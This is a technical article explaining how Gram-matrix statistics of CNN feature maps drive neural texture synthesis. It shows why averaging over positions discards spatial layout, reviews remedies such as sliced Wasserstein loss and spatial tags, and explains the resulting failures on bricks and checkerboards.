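# Loss of spatial arrangement in spatially pooled activation statistics

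## Feature maps, Gram matrices and texture synthesis

A visual texture, such as gravel or tree bark, is an image or part of one that looks much the same wherever one samples it. Two photographs of the same gravel path differ at almost every pixel, yet people recognise the same material in both, so researchers have long described textures by statistics averaged over the whole picture. One influential statistic is the Gram matrix. To compute it, researchers run an image through a neural network built to recognise objects, multiply the strengths of pairs of visual features at each position, and average the products over all positions. The resulting table records which features occur together in the image but not where. An image rebuilt from Gram matrices alone can pass for the original if the original shows gravel, but if it shows an object, the new image tends to be a jumble of plausible fragments.

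The statistic is mainly used for texture synthesis, making a new image whose statistics match those of an example. It also underlies style transfer, which repaints one picture in the style of another. *Gram-MMD* (2026), a measure of image realism, deliberately averages over positions so that two pictures do not count as similar just because they have similar compositions.

### Convolutional layers and receptive fields

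A colour image is a grid of pixels with three numbers each, for red, green and blue. A convolutional network transforms this grid through a series of layers. Each convolutional layer has a set of filters, which are small blocks of weights, typically 3 × 3 positions wide and as deep as the layer's input. At every position, the network multiplies the values under the filter by the weights and sums the products. Most networks then replace negative results with zero. The weights stay the same across the image, so a filter that gives a large value at a red edge in one corner gives the same value at an identical edge elsewhere. Each resulting number is an activation, and the grid of activations from one filter is a feature map, or channel. The activations of all channels at one position form that position's feature vector.

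The standard network for texture work is VGG-19, the deepest network in Simonyan and Zisserman's *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (2014). They trained it to sort 1.3 million photographs into 1,000 classes. It has 16 convolutional layers in five blocks, with 64, 128, 256, 512 and 512 channels respectively. Texture synthesis omits the three final layers, which combine all positions into class scores. Each block ends in a pooling layer, which keeps the maximum of every 2 × 2 neighbourhood and so halves the height and width of the feature maps. The first four blocks therefore reduce an image of 224 × 224 pixels to 14 × 14 positions. Layers are named by block, so conv3_1 is the first convolutional layer of the third block and pool4 is the pooling layer at the end of the fourth.

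The word "pooling" causes some confusion because it refers to two different operations. A pooling layer produces a coarser map that keeps the rough spatial arrangement, whereas a spatially pooled statistic, such as an entry of the Gram matrix, averages over the entire map to give a single number.

The receptive field of an activation is the region of the input image that can affect it. In the first layer this is 3 × 3 pixels. A filter in the second layer combines 3 × 3 of those activations, so its receptive field is 5 × 5 pixels, and in the third layer, with no pooling in between, the field is 7 × 7. Pooling makes the field grow faster in later layers because neighbouring activations then correspond to positions further apart in the image. In VGG-19 the field is 24 pixels wide at conv3_1, 124 at pool4 and 268 at pool5, which is wider than the 224-pixel training images. These widths are upper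 limits. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017) showed in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* that the influence of pixels has a Gaussian distribution and that the effective field occupies only a fraction of the theoretical one.

### The Gram matrix

Take a layer with $N$ channels and $M$ positions, and write $F_{ik}$ for the activation of channel $i$ at position $k$. The Gram matrix has the entries

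$$G_{ij} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=1}^{M} F_{ik}F_{jk}.$$

An entry $G_{ij}$ is large when channels $i$ and $j$ are strongly active at the same positions. The diagonal entry $G_{ii}$ is the mean square of a single channel. Since $G_{ij}$ equals $G_{ji}$, the matrix has $N(N+1)/2$ distinct entries, which is 2,080 for a layer of 64 channels and 131,328 for one of 512. Its size depends on the number of channels, not the size of the image. The Gram matrix is computed without subtracting each channel's mean, so the average strength of a feature also affects the entries. They are therefore not correlations in the statistical sense, although many authors call them that.

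A case with two channels and four positions is small enough to do by hand.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channel 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Channel 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

The diagonal entries are $G_{11} = (4+0+1+1)/4 = 1.5$ and $G_{22} = (1+0+9+0)/4 = 2.5$. The products of the two channels give $G_{12} = (2+0+3+0)/4 = 1.25$, and therefore

$$G = \begin{pmatrix} 1.5 & 1.25 \\ 1.25 & 2.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

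Shifting channel 2 one step to the right, with its last value wrapping round to the front, gives 0, 1, 0, 3. Its diagonal entry stays at 2.5 because the channel still contains the same four numbers. The shared entry falls to $(0+0+0+3)/4 = 0.75$ because the two features now coincide only at position 4. If channel 1 stood for vertical edges and channel 2 for redness, the lower value would reflect a weaker tendency for redness and vertical edges to occur in the same place.

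### From Julesz's conjecture to wavelet statistics

The idea that averages might define a texture is much older than these networks. In 1962 the vision scientist Béla Julesz observed that people tell some pairs of textures apart at a glance and others only after scrutiny, and he asked whether image statistics could predict which. About a decade later he and his co-workers hypothesized that people cannot spontaneously distinguish textures with the same first-order and second-order statistics, as Yellott recounts in *Implications of triple correlation uniqueness for texture statistics and the Julesz conjecture* (1993). First-order statistics describe how often each shade occurs. Second-order statistics describe how often two pixels separated by a given distance and direction have a given pair of shades, and third-order statistics do the same for triangles of pixels.

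The conjecture held up in many experiments in the 1970s. Then counterexamples appeared, several from Julesz's own laboratory, and by 1981 he had abandoned it for a theory based on local features. Yellott later found a flaw in most of these counterexamples. The random procedures that generated the images had equal second-order statistics on average, but the individual images people saw did not. He constructed pairs of images with exactly equal second-order statistics that still look different at a glance, so the conjecture does seem to be false.

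He also proved that third-order statistics determine any finite image up to a shift. The third-order version of the conjecture is therefore trivially true, because two images that share these statistics are the same image. A statistic can evidently fail as a description of texture by retaining too much information as well as too little. It has to specify the overall appearance of the gravel without specifying the individual stones.

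In *A Parametric Texture Model Based on Joint Statistics of Complex Wavelet Coefficients*, Portilla and Simoncelli (2000) looked for such statistics in the responses of filters. Inspired by what was known of early vision, they decomposed greyscale images with wavelets, which are small wave-like filters, at four orientations and four scales. From the responses they computed 710 numbers. Some describe the distribution of pixel values. Others are autocorrelations, which are average products of an image with slightly shifted copies of itself and are necessary for reproducing periodic patterns. The rest relate the strength and phase of responses at different orientations and scales. Portilla and Simoncelli chose these statistics by synthesising a large library of textures, sorting the failures, and adding a statistic for whatever was most visibly missing. Removing any one group of statistics made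 the synthesis of some textures fail.

Their paper also explains why synthesis is a demanding test. If a set of statistics misses something people can see, sorting a collection of photographs by those statistics will rarely reveal the gap, because the collection is unlikely to contain two pictures that have equal statistics but look different. Synthesis produces such a pair deliberately, by starting from random noise and changing it until its statistics equal those of an example image. The two images must then share whatever the statistics determine, but they can differ in anything the statistics omit. When Portilla and Simoncelli gave their model a drawing of scattered ellipses, the new image had black lines of the right thickness and curvature, but most of the lines did not close, because none of the 710 statistics required them to.

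A failure of this sort is close to conclusive, provided the search has matched the statistics. A success is weaker evidence, because many images share any given set of values, and the starting noise and search method affect which one the search produces. Other images with the same values may still look unconvincing. The test also assumes that averages over a single picture can represent the texture in general. Tesileanu, Piasini and Balasubramanian (2022), in *Efficient processing of natural scenes in visual cortex*, defend this assumption by arguing that people usually need only one sufficiently large patch to identify a texture. The assumption is clearly wrong for a photograph of a room, because the floor and the ceiling have different statistics.

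There is some evidence that the images people call textures are roughly those that such statistics can reproduce. *Textures vs Non-Textures*, which used 500 natural images, found that the more an image looked like a texture to observers, the more closely its Portilla–Simoncelli synthesis resembled it.

### The Gatys procedure

Gatys, Ecker and Bethge (2015), in *Texture Synthesis Using Convolutional Neural Networks*, kept the scheme of analysis and synthesis but replaced the wavelets with VGG-19 and the hand-picked list of statistics with the Gram matrix. This made the model simpler to state. It also removed the explicit products between neighbouring positions, so any information about spatial arrangement had to come from the features themselves.

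Gatys and colleagues first passed the example texture through the convolutional part of VGG-19 and computed a Gram matrix $G^l$ for each chosen layer $l$. Together, these matrices served as the complete description of the texture. They had already modified the network by replacing maximum pooling with average pooling, which gave slightly cleaner images, and by rescaling the weights so that every filter had a mean activation of one.

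Synthesis starts from an image of white noise, in which every pixel is random. The same network turns the noise into feature maps and then into Gram matrices $\hat G^l$. With the Gram matrix defined as an average, and for two images of equal size, the mismatch in layer $l$ and the total loss are

$$E_l = \frac{1}{4N_l^2}\sum_{i,j}\left(\hat G^l_{ij}-G^l_{ij}\right)^2, \qquad \mathcal{L} = \sum_l w_l E_l,$$

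where $N_l$ is the number of channels and $w_l$ is a weight, which Gatys and colleagues set to one for the layers in use and to zero for the others. (They define $G$ as a sum, and so their formula also divides by the squared number of positions.)

The next step is to find out how each activation should change to reduce the loss. If $\hat f_k$ is the feature vector of the new image at position $k$, and the layer has $M_l$ positions, differentiating gives

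$$\frac{\partial E_l}{\partial \hat f_k} = \frac{1}{N_l^2 M_l}\left(\hat G^l - G^l\right)\hat f_k.$$

The matrix in brackets is the same at every position, so no position in the new image has its own target. The correction at each position depends only on the features that the noise and earlier steps have produced there. Backpropagation, the chain rule applied backwards through the layers, converts these corrections into a gradient for every pixel. L-BFGS, an optimisation method that uses recent gradients to choose its steps, then updates the pixels while the network's weights stay fixed. The cycle repeats until the Gram matrices nearly agree. Starting from a different noise image produces a different sample of the texture.

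The result depends heavily on which layers are used. With conv1_1 alone, the new images had little structure and looked much like noise with a matched spectrum. Adding layers produced structure at increasingly large scales, as expected from the growing receptive fields. With all layers up to pool4, Gatys and colleagues obtained natural textures almost indistinguishable from the originals, and layers beyond pool4 brought no improvement. Synthesis failed when they replaced VGG-19's trained weights with random ones. However, *GramStatTexNet* (DuTell, Yun and colleagues, 2026) reports that later work succeeded with a single layer of random filters.

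The full description, which uses all the layers up to pool4, has about 852,000 distinct Gram entries, whereas a colour image of 256 × 256 pixels has only 196,608 numbers. The synthesised images are still not copies of the original, so many of the entries must be redundant, or the match must be loose enough to allow different images. Gatys and colleagues tried several ways to reduce the description.

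| What the synthesis matches | Numbers |
|---|---|
| Gram matrices of all layers up to pool4 | about 852,000 |
| Gram matrices of conv1_1 and pool1 to pool4 | about 177,000 |
| The same five layers, reduced to 64 principal components each | about 10,000 |
| Only the mean of each channel in those five layers | 1,024 |

Reducing the number to 177,000 caused hardly any visible loss of quality. Using 64 principal components per layer, the combinations of channels that account for most of the variation in the feature vectors, also had little effect on the images. Even the 1,024 channel means, which contain no products, produced what Gatys and colleagues called interesting textures.

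Later work has confirmed that much smaller descriptions suffice. In 2026, DuTell and colleagues returned to wavelet-like filters but computed a full Gram matrix from them. This gave 28,929 statistics, about a thirtieth as many as Gatys and colleagues used. The DuTell syntheses scored better than the Gatys syntheses on classical measures of image similarity but worse on measures based on deep networks. Some of these network-based measures rely on the same VGG features that the Gatys procedure matches.

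Older texture models remain in use alongside newer ones. To compare human and machine vision, de Paolis, Baroni and colleagues (2026), in *Texture Representations in Deep Vision Models*, generated textures from the same 5,640 photographs using pixel statistics, the Portilla–Simoncelli model and the Gatys procedure. In 2015, Gatys and colleagues generated a larger gallery of natural textures with a reduced version of their procedure, which used one layer per scale and 177,000 numbers. They noted some failures on very regular, man-made structures such as brick walls. De Paolis, Anselmi and colleagues (2026), in *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks*, applied the same one-layer-per-scale approach to twelve networks.

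## What averaging over positions removes and what survives it

The failures on brick walls probably arise because the Gram matrix averages over positions. The average does not depend on the order of the feature vectors, so a regular arrangement can have exactly the same matrix as a scrambled one. Gatys and colleagues wanted this property because they reasoned that textures are stationary by definition, so a texture model should ignore position.

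### The invariance

Let $F$ be the matrix of all activations in a layer, with one row per channel and one column per position. Column $k$ is the feature vector $f_k$. The Gram matrix is then

$$G = \frac{1}{M}FF^\top = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=1}^{M} f_k f_k^\top .$$

The order of the terms in a sum makes no difference, so neither does the order of the columns. In matrix form, reordering the columns means multiplying $F$ on the right by a permutation matrix $\Pi$, which has a single 1 in each row and column and zeros elsewhere. Such a matrix satisfies $\Pi\Pi^\top = I$, and therefore

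$$(F\Pi)(F\Pi)^\top = F\,\Pi\Pi^\top F^\top = FF^\top .$$

The proof uses only the fact that $\Pi\Pi^\top = I$. Every orthogonal matrix $U$ has this property, including all rotations and reflections of $M$-dimensional space as well as the permutations, so $FU$ has the same Gram matrix as $F$. Conversely, if two feature matrices of the same size have the same Gram matrix, some orthogonal $U$ turns one into the other.

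Most orthogonal matrices blend the feature vectors of different positions rather than just reordering them. For example, a rotation can turn a single channel's activations at two positions from 5 and 0 into 3 and 4. The mean square is 12.5 in both cases, since $25 + 0 = 9 + 16$, so the Gram matrix does not distinguish one strong response from two moderate ones. In *A Sliced Wasserstein Loss for Neural Texture Synthesis*, Heitz, Vanhoey and colleagues (2020) attribute uneven contrast across the image, a common flaw of Gram syntheses, to this kind of missing information.

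Reversing the sign of a feature vector also leaves the matrix unchanged. *Style is a Distribution of Features* (2020) suggests that this is a major reason why style transfer works much worse with a batch-normalised VGG-19. Batch normalisation gives every channel a mean of zero, so the features of the new image are more likely to end up on the opposite side of the origin from those of the example. Activations in the ordinary VGG-19 cannot be negative, which rules out sign reversals and many of the rotations but still allows the change from 5 and 0 to 3 and 4, as well as every permutation.

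Adding channels does not prevent the loss of spatial arrangement. In the fifth block of VGG-19, the Gram matrix of a 224 × 224 image has more distinct entries than the layer has activations, but reordering the layer's 196 columns, one per position, still gives the same matrix.

### Two layouts with one Gram matrix

A ring of eight positions with two channels, A and B, is enough to show how averaging over positions affects a pattern. Position 8 is next to position 1.

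| Layout | Channel A | Channel B | Mean of AA | Mean of BB | Mean of AB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 10101010 | 01010101 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Q | 11110000 | 00001111 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

Each channel is active at four of the eight positions, which gives the two values of 0.5. A and B are never active together, which gives the 0. If A stands for dark and B for light, P is a row of fine stripes and Q is a dark half beside a light half. Reordering the columns of P as 1, 3, 5, 7, 2, 4, 6, 8 produces Q. The average product of A with a copy of itself shifted by one position is 0 for P and 0.375 for Q, so it would distinguish them, but the Gram matrix contains only products taken at the same position.

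There are 70 ways to put four A's and four B's on the ring, and all of them have this Gram matrix. If layouts that differ only by a rotation count as the same, 10 distinct layouts remain.

In synthesis, a search can therefore stop at the wrong pattern with a perfect score. If the example is P and the new image has reached Q, $\hat G - G$ is zero, so no position receives a correction, and neither a better optimiser nor a longer run would change the image.

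### What one activation can carry

In this example, each activation depends on only one position. A filter that covers two neighbouring positions would distinguish the layouts. Let channel C be active wherever an A has a B immediately to its right. C is active at four positions in P and one in Q, so the mean of CC is 0.5 for P and 0.125 for Q. The averaging is the same as before, but the arrangement of the pair survives because it affects the value of a single activation before the averaging.

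The same method fails for patterns wider than the filter. Consider the rings 11001100 and 11101000, where 1 stands for A and 0 for B. The first repeats every four positions and the second does not, but both contain each of the pairs 11, 10, 01 and 00 exactly twice. Any set of channels whose activations depend only on pairs of neighbours will therefore have the same Gram matrix on both rings.

The off-diagonal entries preserve a second kind of arrangement, which is how different features occur together at the same position. Berger and Memisevic (2016), in *Incorporating Long-Range Consistency in CNN-Based Texture Generation*, tested how much these entries matter by matching only the diagonal. In the resulting images, distinct parts of the example's objects encroached on one another. The parts held together better when the full matrix was matched.

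Linear, wave-like filters are a simple case that shows how the diagonal entries differ from the joint activity of several filters. A sharp edge is a sum of waves of several frequencies whose phases line up at one point, and a blurred edge or a ridge needs a different alignment. The diagonal entries give the strength of each wave, which affects how an image looks much less than the phases do. The joint activity of several filters at one point depends on the alignment. In deeper layers the features are no longer simple waves, so the argument becomes an analogy.

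In principle, products at a single position could also describe a long-range relation, such as a window with another window 60 pixels to its right. The layer would need a channel that was active at the first window because of the second. Berger and Memisevic point out that each feature would then need many displaced copies, one for every such relation, but a layer has only a few hundred channels. They say the matrix does not capture the global arrangement of objects.

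### Overlapping receptive fields

The algebra concerns feature matrices, and most rearranged feature matrices do not correspond to any image. Neighbouring activations in the first layer of VGG-19 have receptive fields that share six of their nine pixels. A feature vector moved to a new position would usually imply different values for the shared pixels than its new neighbours do. The first layer also turns the three values of each pixel into 64 activations, so images can produce only a very small part of all possible feature matrices. For two images to have equal Gram matrices, two feature matrices with the same Gram matrix must both belong to this small part.

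Two images with different layouts can have the same Gram matrices. For example, a photograph might show a cup and a book on a plain grey background, with a gap between them wider than any receptive field in use. Moving the cup further from the book, by a multiple of the spacing between positions in the deepest layer, shifts the feature vectors that depend on the cup without changing their values. As long as both objects stay well away from the border, every layer has the same collection of feature vectors before and after the move, so its Gram matrix is unchanged.

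For images without large empty areas, overlap preserves more than one might expect. Mathematicians have studied an idealised form of the question under the name of shotgun assembly, after the method of reading DNA from overlapping fragments. Colour each cell of an $n \times n$ grid at random with one of $r$ equally likely colours, then cut out every $k \times k$ window and mix up the windows. *Reconstruction of graph colourings* (2023) proves that for large grids the windows almost certainly determine the whole picture if

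$$k \ge \sqrt{2\log_r n} + \tfrac12 + \varepsilon,$$

and almost certainly do not if $k \le \sqrt{2\log_r n} - \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is any fixed positive number. For black and white noise on a grid of 224 × 224 cells, the square root is about 4. Taken at face value for a grid of that size, the theorem implies that windows of 5 × 5 cells suffice, even though nobody has recorded where any of them came from.

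Gaudio, Guan and Jin (2026), in *Shotgun Assembly of the Non-Uniform Labeled Lattice Model*, describe a simple condition that makes such reconstruction possible, namely that no window of width $k-1$ occurs twice in the picture. One can then start with any window of width $k$ and find another that shares a part of width $k-1$ with it. Since that part occurs only once, the two windows must be neighbours, and repeating the step rebuilds the grid.

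Their own theorem concerns grids in which some colours are more common than others. Reconstruction almost certainly fails when

$$k^2 \le (1-\varepsilon)\,\frac{\log n^2}{H},$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the colours, a measure of how hard it is to predict the colour of a cell. If nine cells in ten are white, the threshold on a grid of 224 × 224 rises from about 4 cells to nearly 6. More predictable pictures need larger windows.

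A brick wall is predictable in a stronger sense, because its cells are not independent and whole windows recur at every brick. An overlap that fits one neighbour then fits hundreds, so the argument from unique overlaps fails. The rings 11001100 and 11101000 are a small example. Both contain the same four overlapping pairs, each twice, so the pairs can be assembled into either ring. Overlap therefore protects regular textures least, and errors in their layout are also the most conspicuous.

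The theorems require the exact content of every window, which is far more than a Gram matrix provides. Kato and Harada (2015), in *Image Reconstruction from Bag-of-Visual-Words*, studied a case between these extremes. They cut images of 128 × 128 pixels into 169 overlapping patches, replaced each patch with the nearest of 8,192 standard descriptors, and kept only the count of each descriptor. To restore the layout, they learned from a million other photographs which descriptors tend to be neighbours and where in the frame each tends to lie, then searched for the most natural arrangement.

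In a test on 101 images, their method put 26% of the pieces in the correct position and recovered 54% of the neighbouring pairs, compared with 1.4% and 1.6% for a random arrangement. It worked best for simple objects on plain backgrounds and was weak on complicated shapes and textures. Part of its success came from the other photographs rather than the bag of descriptors, because they supplied general knowledge about photographs, such as that sky belongs at the top. A method can therefore recover a good deal of layout from an unordered description, but it needs outside knowledge and a search designed for the purpose, and Gram synthesis has neither.

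### The image border as a landmark

Gatys and colleagues found one case in which an object's absolute position survived the averaging. A yellow box in the bottom left corner of one of their example images reappeared towards the bottom left of the synthesised textures. In the feature maps of VGG-19, they found that some channels, at least from conv3_1 onwards, were strongly active only along the edges of the image.

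Zero-padding may explain why some information about position survives averaging. A 3 × 3 filter centred on a pixel at the edge extends beyond the image, and VGG-19 fills the missing places with zeros. A row of zeros next to ordinary pixels is a distinctive pattern, so a filter can respond to the edge of the frame much as it responds to any other edge. If a channel responds to the border in this way, its average products with other channels contain information about position. For example, a high average product of the border channel and a yellow channel means that yellow occurs at the border.

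This is consistent with the invariance. Reordering the columns of $F$ would move the border activations with everything else and leave the Gram matrix unchanged. But synthesis changes pixels rather than columns, and the network recreates the border activations at the actual border of each new image, so the only way to match the product is to put yellow there.

Islam, Kowal and colleagues showed in *Global Pooling, More than Meets the Eye* (2021) how much information about position can pass through an average in this way. They placed a small photograph in one cell of a black grid and trained a network to name the cell, using only the mean of each channel over all positions. Accuracy was 100% on grids of 3 × 3, 5 × 5 and 7 × 7 cells. It stayed at 100% when they replaced zero-padding with reflected or repeated pixels, so zero-padding is not the only possible source of the position information.

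In a second network, Islam and colleagues shuffled the channel means before the final step. With zero-padding, accuracy in naming the cell fell to 78.8%, 37.8% and 21.4% on the three grids. Accuracy in naming the object fell much less, for example from 82.1% to 69.9% on the largest grid. They conclude that position depends mainly on which channel is active, whereas object identity depends far less on channel order.

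They trained these networks to report location, so the perfect scores show that channels can carry location, but not that they usually do. However, further tests also recovered position from networks trained for ordinary image classification and segmentation. For texture synthesis, the leak is mostly a nuisance. It can tie a feature to the frame, as with the yellow box, but it doesn't help place one brick relative to the next in the middle of a wall.

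### Kernels, histograms and the full distribution

Since the Gram matrix misses more than order, one might hope that a more complete statistic would also restore the layout. Researchers have developed several, and the textures do improve. Li, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Demystifying Neural Style Transfer*, supplied the framework that makes it easy to compare them. They began by rewriting the sum of squared entries of a Gram matrix:

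$$\sum_{i,j}G_{ij}^2=\frac{1}{M^2}\sum_{k,m}\sum_{i,j}F_{ik}F_{jk}F_{im}F_{jm}=\frac{1}{M^2}\sum_{k,m}\left(f_k^\top f_m\right)^2 .$$

The left side runs over pairs of channels and the right side over pairs of positions. Applying the same step to each part of the squared difference between two Gram matrices gives

$$\sum_{i,j}\left(\hat G_{ij}-G_{ij}\right)^2=\frac{1}{M^2}\sum_{k,m}\left[(\hat f_k^\top \hat f_m)^2+(f_k^\top f_m)^2-2(\hat f_k^\top f_m)^2\right].$$

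The right side is the squared maximum mean discrepancy, which measures how far apart two sets of samples are using a kernel, a function that scores the similarity of two vectors. Here the samples are the feature vectors and the kernel is $(x^\top y)^2$. The sum includes every pair of vectors, whether their positions are adjacent or at opposite ends of the image. Li and colleagues note that the loss therefore ignores position, which they regard as desirable for style transfer.

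Other kernels give other losses. The linear kernel $x^\top y$ compares only the channel means. The kernel $(x^\top y + c)^2$ expands to $(x^\top y)^2 + 2c\,x^\top y + c^2$, so for positive $c$ it compares both the Gram matrices and the means, and reversing all signs gives a nonzero loss unless the means are zero. With a Gaussian kernel, $\exp(-\|x-y\|^2/2\sigma^2)$, the discrepancy is zero only if the two distributions of feature vectors are identical. Li and colleagues got reasonable style transfers with all three kernels, and also by matching the mean and standard deviation of each channel. The linear kernel produced thicker strokes in the upper layers and the polynomial kernel produced finer grain, but the linear results were good enough for them to conclude that products of features are not essential to style transfer.

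Another way to add information is to use a histogram of each channel, which shows how often each activation strength occurs and so distinguishes activations of 5 and 0 from activations of 3 and 4. According to Heitz and colleagues, adding these histograms to the Gram loss improves textures significantly, but they still do not determine the full distribution, because separate histograms capture little of how the channels vary together.

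Their own replacement, the sliced Wasserstein loss, does determine it. The computation has four steps:

1. Choose a random direction in the space of feature vectors.
2. Project every feature vector of each image onto that direction, which gives one list of numbers per image.
3. Sort both lists.
4. Average the squared differences between the sorted lists, and repeat for other directions.

The expected loss over all directions is zero only if the two distributions are the same. Heitz and colleagues used as many random directions as the layer has channels, which took about 1.7 to 2.8 times as much computation as the Gram loss. The new textures were uniformly sharp, lacked the oscillating contrast, and looked consistent across example sizes. Because the loss captures the whole distribution, they describe it as the upper bound on the stationary statistics one can extract from the layers.

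The sliced Wasserstein loss cannot distinguish layout P from layout Q, because both contain the feature vector (1, 0) four times and (0, 1) four times. Projecting either layout onto the direction (0.6, 0.8) gives four values of 0.6 and four of 0.8, so the sorted lists are identical. The sorted lists also match in every other direction. Heitz and colleagues illustrate this with features arranged in a checkerboard, a pattern that their loss does not reproduce.

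*A Generative Model for Texture Synthesis Based on Optimal Transport* (Houdard, Papadakis and colleagues, 2020) compares feature distributions by the least total cost of moving one set of vectors onto the other. This method works with raw pixel patches in place of VGG features. Gram matrices of raw patches do not give meaningful textures, so the more complete comparison makes a large difference for patches. The optimal transport method also matches vectors by value, regardless of position.

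These statistics differ in which transformations of the activations leave them unchanged. The Gram matrix stays the same when any orthogonal matrix is applied across positions. For images of equal size, a loss that fixes the full distribution of activation vectors allows only permutations of the positions. No further refinement can rule out these permutations, because any function of an unordered collection gives the same value for every ordering. To preserve layout, a method must encode position in the vectors themselves or compare vectors from different positions.

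### Spatial tags

Heitz and colleagues append a spatial tag, one extra number, to each feature vector, using the same pattern of tags in the example and the new image. For a checkerboard, the tag has one value on dark squares and another on light ones. If the new image has a dark feature where the tag marks a light square, the resulting vector does not occur in the example, so the loss rises.

Tagging the ring's odd positions 1 and its even positions 0 distinguishes the two layouts. In P, all four positions tagged 1 have feature A, whereas in Q, two have A and two have B.

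The tags need no extra loss term and no weight to tune. Heitz and colleagues make the tag values larger than any other component and give the tag a coefficient of 1 in every projection, so sorting groups all positions with the same tag. Both sorted lists have the same tags in the same places, so the tags cancel in the subtraction. This is equivalent to matching a separate distribution for each group of positions.

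For patterns that nearly repeat, they tagged each pixel with its coordinates modulo the period, so that all pixels at the same point of the cycle formed one group. They added tags only to the first two layers of VGG-19. The synthesized images had the example's regular structure at that period and varied randomly in other respects. A user could also paint a new large-scale layout as a mask, and the method would use the mask as the tag and fill the layout with the matching textures.

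In each case the user supplies the information about layout, by noticing the period or drawing the mask, and the optimisation cannot correct the tags if they are wrong. Yin (2022), in *Long Range Constraints for Neural Texture Synthesis Using Sliced Wasserstein Loss*, objects that such tags are not always available and proposes a method that works at several scales without them. Tags can also be too specific. If every position had its own tag, each group would contain one vector, and the loss would compare the two feature maps position by position. The optimisation would then push the output towards a copy of the example, including its layout, and the result would no longer be a new sample of the texture.

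### The position-by-position matrix

The other option is to compare feature vectors from different positions. Multiplying the two factors of the Gram matrix in the opposite order gives $F^\top F$, which has one row and one column for each position. Its entry $(k, m)$ is $f_k^\top f_m$, the similarity between the features at positions $k$ and $m$. Mathematicians also call this a Gram matrix, which can be confusing because the information it keeps and loses is nearly the opposite of what the first matrix keeps and loses.

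| | $FF^\top$ | $F^\top F$ |
|---|---|---|
| Rows and columns | channels | positions |
| An entry compares | two features over all places | two places over all features |
| Size depends on | the number of channels | the size of the image |
| Stays the same under | any orthogonal mixing of positions | any orthogonal mixing of channels |

On the ring, the first row of $F^\top F$ is 10101010 for layout P and 11110000 for layout Q. The row shows which positions resemble position 1, so it reproduces the layout. Swapping A and B everywhere would leave the matrix unchanged, so the matrix shows which positions are alike but not whether a given position holds A or B.

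The squared dot products in the formula of Li and colleagues are the squared entries of such matrices. The Gram loss therefore compares positions, but it sums all the comparisons, so the result does not depend on which positions were compared.

*DINOv3* (2025) uses $F^\top F$ in training a vision model without labels. The 6.7-billion-parameter model divides an image into patches of 16 × 16 pixels and computes a feature vector for each. During long training runs, it kept getting better at classifying whole images, but after about 200,000 steps its features became less useful for segmentation, which assigns each part of an image to an object class. Maps of the similarity between one patch and all the others were smooth and well localised at first but became noisy.

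The remedy, called Gram anchoring, adds the loss

$$\left\|F_S^\top F_S - F_G^\top F_G\right\|^2,$$

where $F_S$ holds the patch features of the model in training and $F_G$ those of an earlier version of it, all scaled to length one. (*DINOv3* stores each patch as a row, so there the product appears as $XX^\top$.) The features themselves can continue to change, provided that the pattern of similarities between patches remains the same. The developers switched the loss on only after a million steps, and performance on segmentation and similar tasks improved significantly within the next 10,000.

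A loss that matches $F^\top F$ would not suit texture synthesis, because it requires position $k$ in one image to correspond to position $k$ in the other. That correspondence holds when two versions of a model process the same picture. But a new sample of gravel should have its stones in different places from the example, and the loss would penalise it for that.

Channel means, the simplest pooled statistic, can even obscure relations between positions. *What matters for Representation Alignment* (2025) reports that the mean of the patch features contains substantial information about the whole image but reduces the contrast between individual patches. This happens because, if $f_k = \mu + d_k$, where $\mu$ is the mean over positions, every entry of $F^\top F$ contains the same term $\mu^\top\mu$, and when this term is large, all patches look alike. Removing part of the mean helped transfer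 spatial structure from one model to another.

Preserving relations within an image does not preserve all local information. Weng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Locality Trade-off in Masked Patch Self-Distillation*, trained models of two sizes with Gram anchoring and tested whether patches from a small crop could be matched to the right region of the full image. In the smaller model, matching accuracy rose from 24.8% to 30.1%, and to 40.8% when the initial anchor came from a model trained without patch prediction. In the larger model, this kind of initial anchor made colour and texture easier to recover from the features but lowered matching accuracy.

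Weng and colleagues suggest, as one possible explanation, that the loss constrains similarities within a view but not between views. This fits the invariance of $F^\top F$ to rotations of the channels. If the channels of the crop and the full image were rotated differently, the similarities within each would stay the same, but the similarities between them, which matching depends on, would change.

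## Failures on regular, periodic and long-range textures

A regular layout and a scrambled one can have the same Gram matrix. Overlapping receptive fields rule out many layouts, so synthesis from a real photograph need not produce a scrambled one, but it often does when the elements of the texture repeat at fixed intervals.

### Bricks, checkerboards and windows

Brick walls are the standard example. Gatys and colleagues listed them among the failures of their method, and Berger and Memisevic used a regular brick wall to show that the method does not reproduce non-local structure. In these syntheses the brick and mortar look right close up, but the horizontal rows of bricks drift up or down, break off or run into each other.

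In *Texture Synthesis Through Convolutional Neural Networks and Spectrum Constraints*, Liu and Gousseau (2016) ran the Gatys procedure on a checkerboard, two brick walls and a building with rows of windows. The checkerboard and the walls kept their local appearance but lost their large-scale order, so the squares no longer formed one grid. Liu and Gousseau restored the order in all three by also matching the power spectrum. The building's windows fell out of line too, and matching the spectrum made them more regular, but the result was still not fully satisfactory.

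They also tried zellige, mosaic tilework with intricate repeating ornament. Even with the extra constraint, some faults remained in the overall arrangement. The global structure of another image was too complex for their method.

All these images are nearly periodic, with almost fixed spacing but variation among the individual bricks or tiles. A synthesis has to keep the spacing and randomise the variation. Near-regular textures are difficult for statistical models in general because randomness and regularity are what Berger and Memisevic describe as adversarial properties.

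Long thin structures, such as veins in marble or cracks in dry mud, could fail in a related way by stopping where they should continue, but the evidence for this is weaker. One clear case, Portilla and Simoncelli's unclosed ellipses, comes from the older wavelet model, and in the experiment described below, observers could not tell a photograph of cracks from its Gram syntheses.

One possible reason is that a loose end is a local feature. If cracks in the example rarely stop, a channel that responds to the ends of lines has a low mean square there, and every false ending in the new image raises that channel's mean square in the new image. A window out of line with a distant window may leave no local trace.

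### How small errors add up

Suppose that synthesis produces a checkerboard in an image of 256 × 256 pixels, and that each square should be 8 pixels wide but is too wide or too narrow by an independent error of typically 1 pixel. These errors add up as a random walk, so the typical error of position after $n$ squares is $\sqrt{n}$ pixels. It is 2 pixels after 4 squares and 4 pixels after 16 squares, halfway across the image. An error of 4 pixels is half a square, so a border may lie where the middle of a square belongs.

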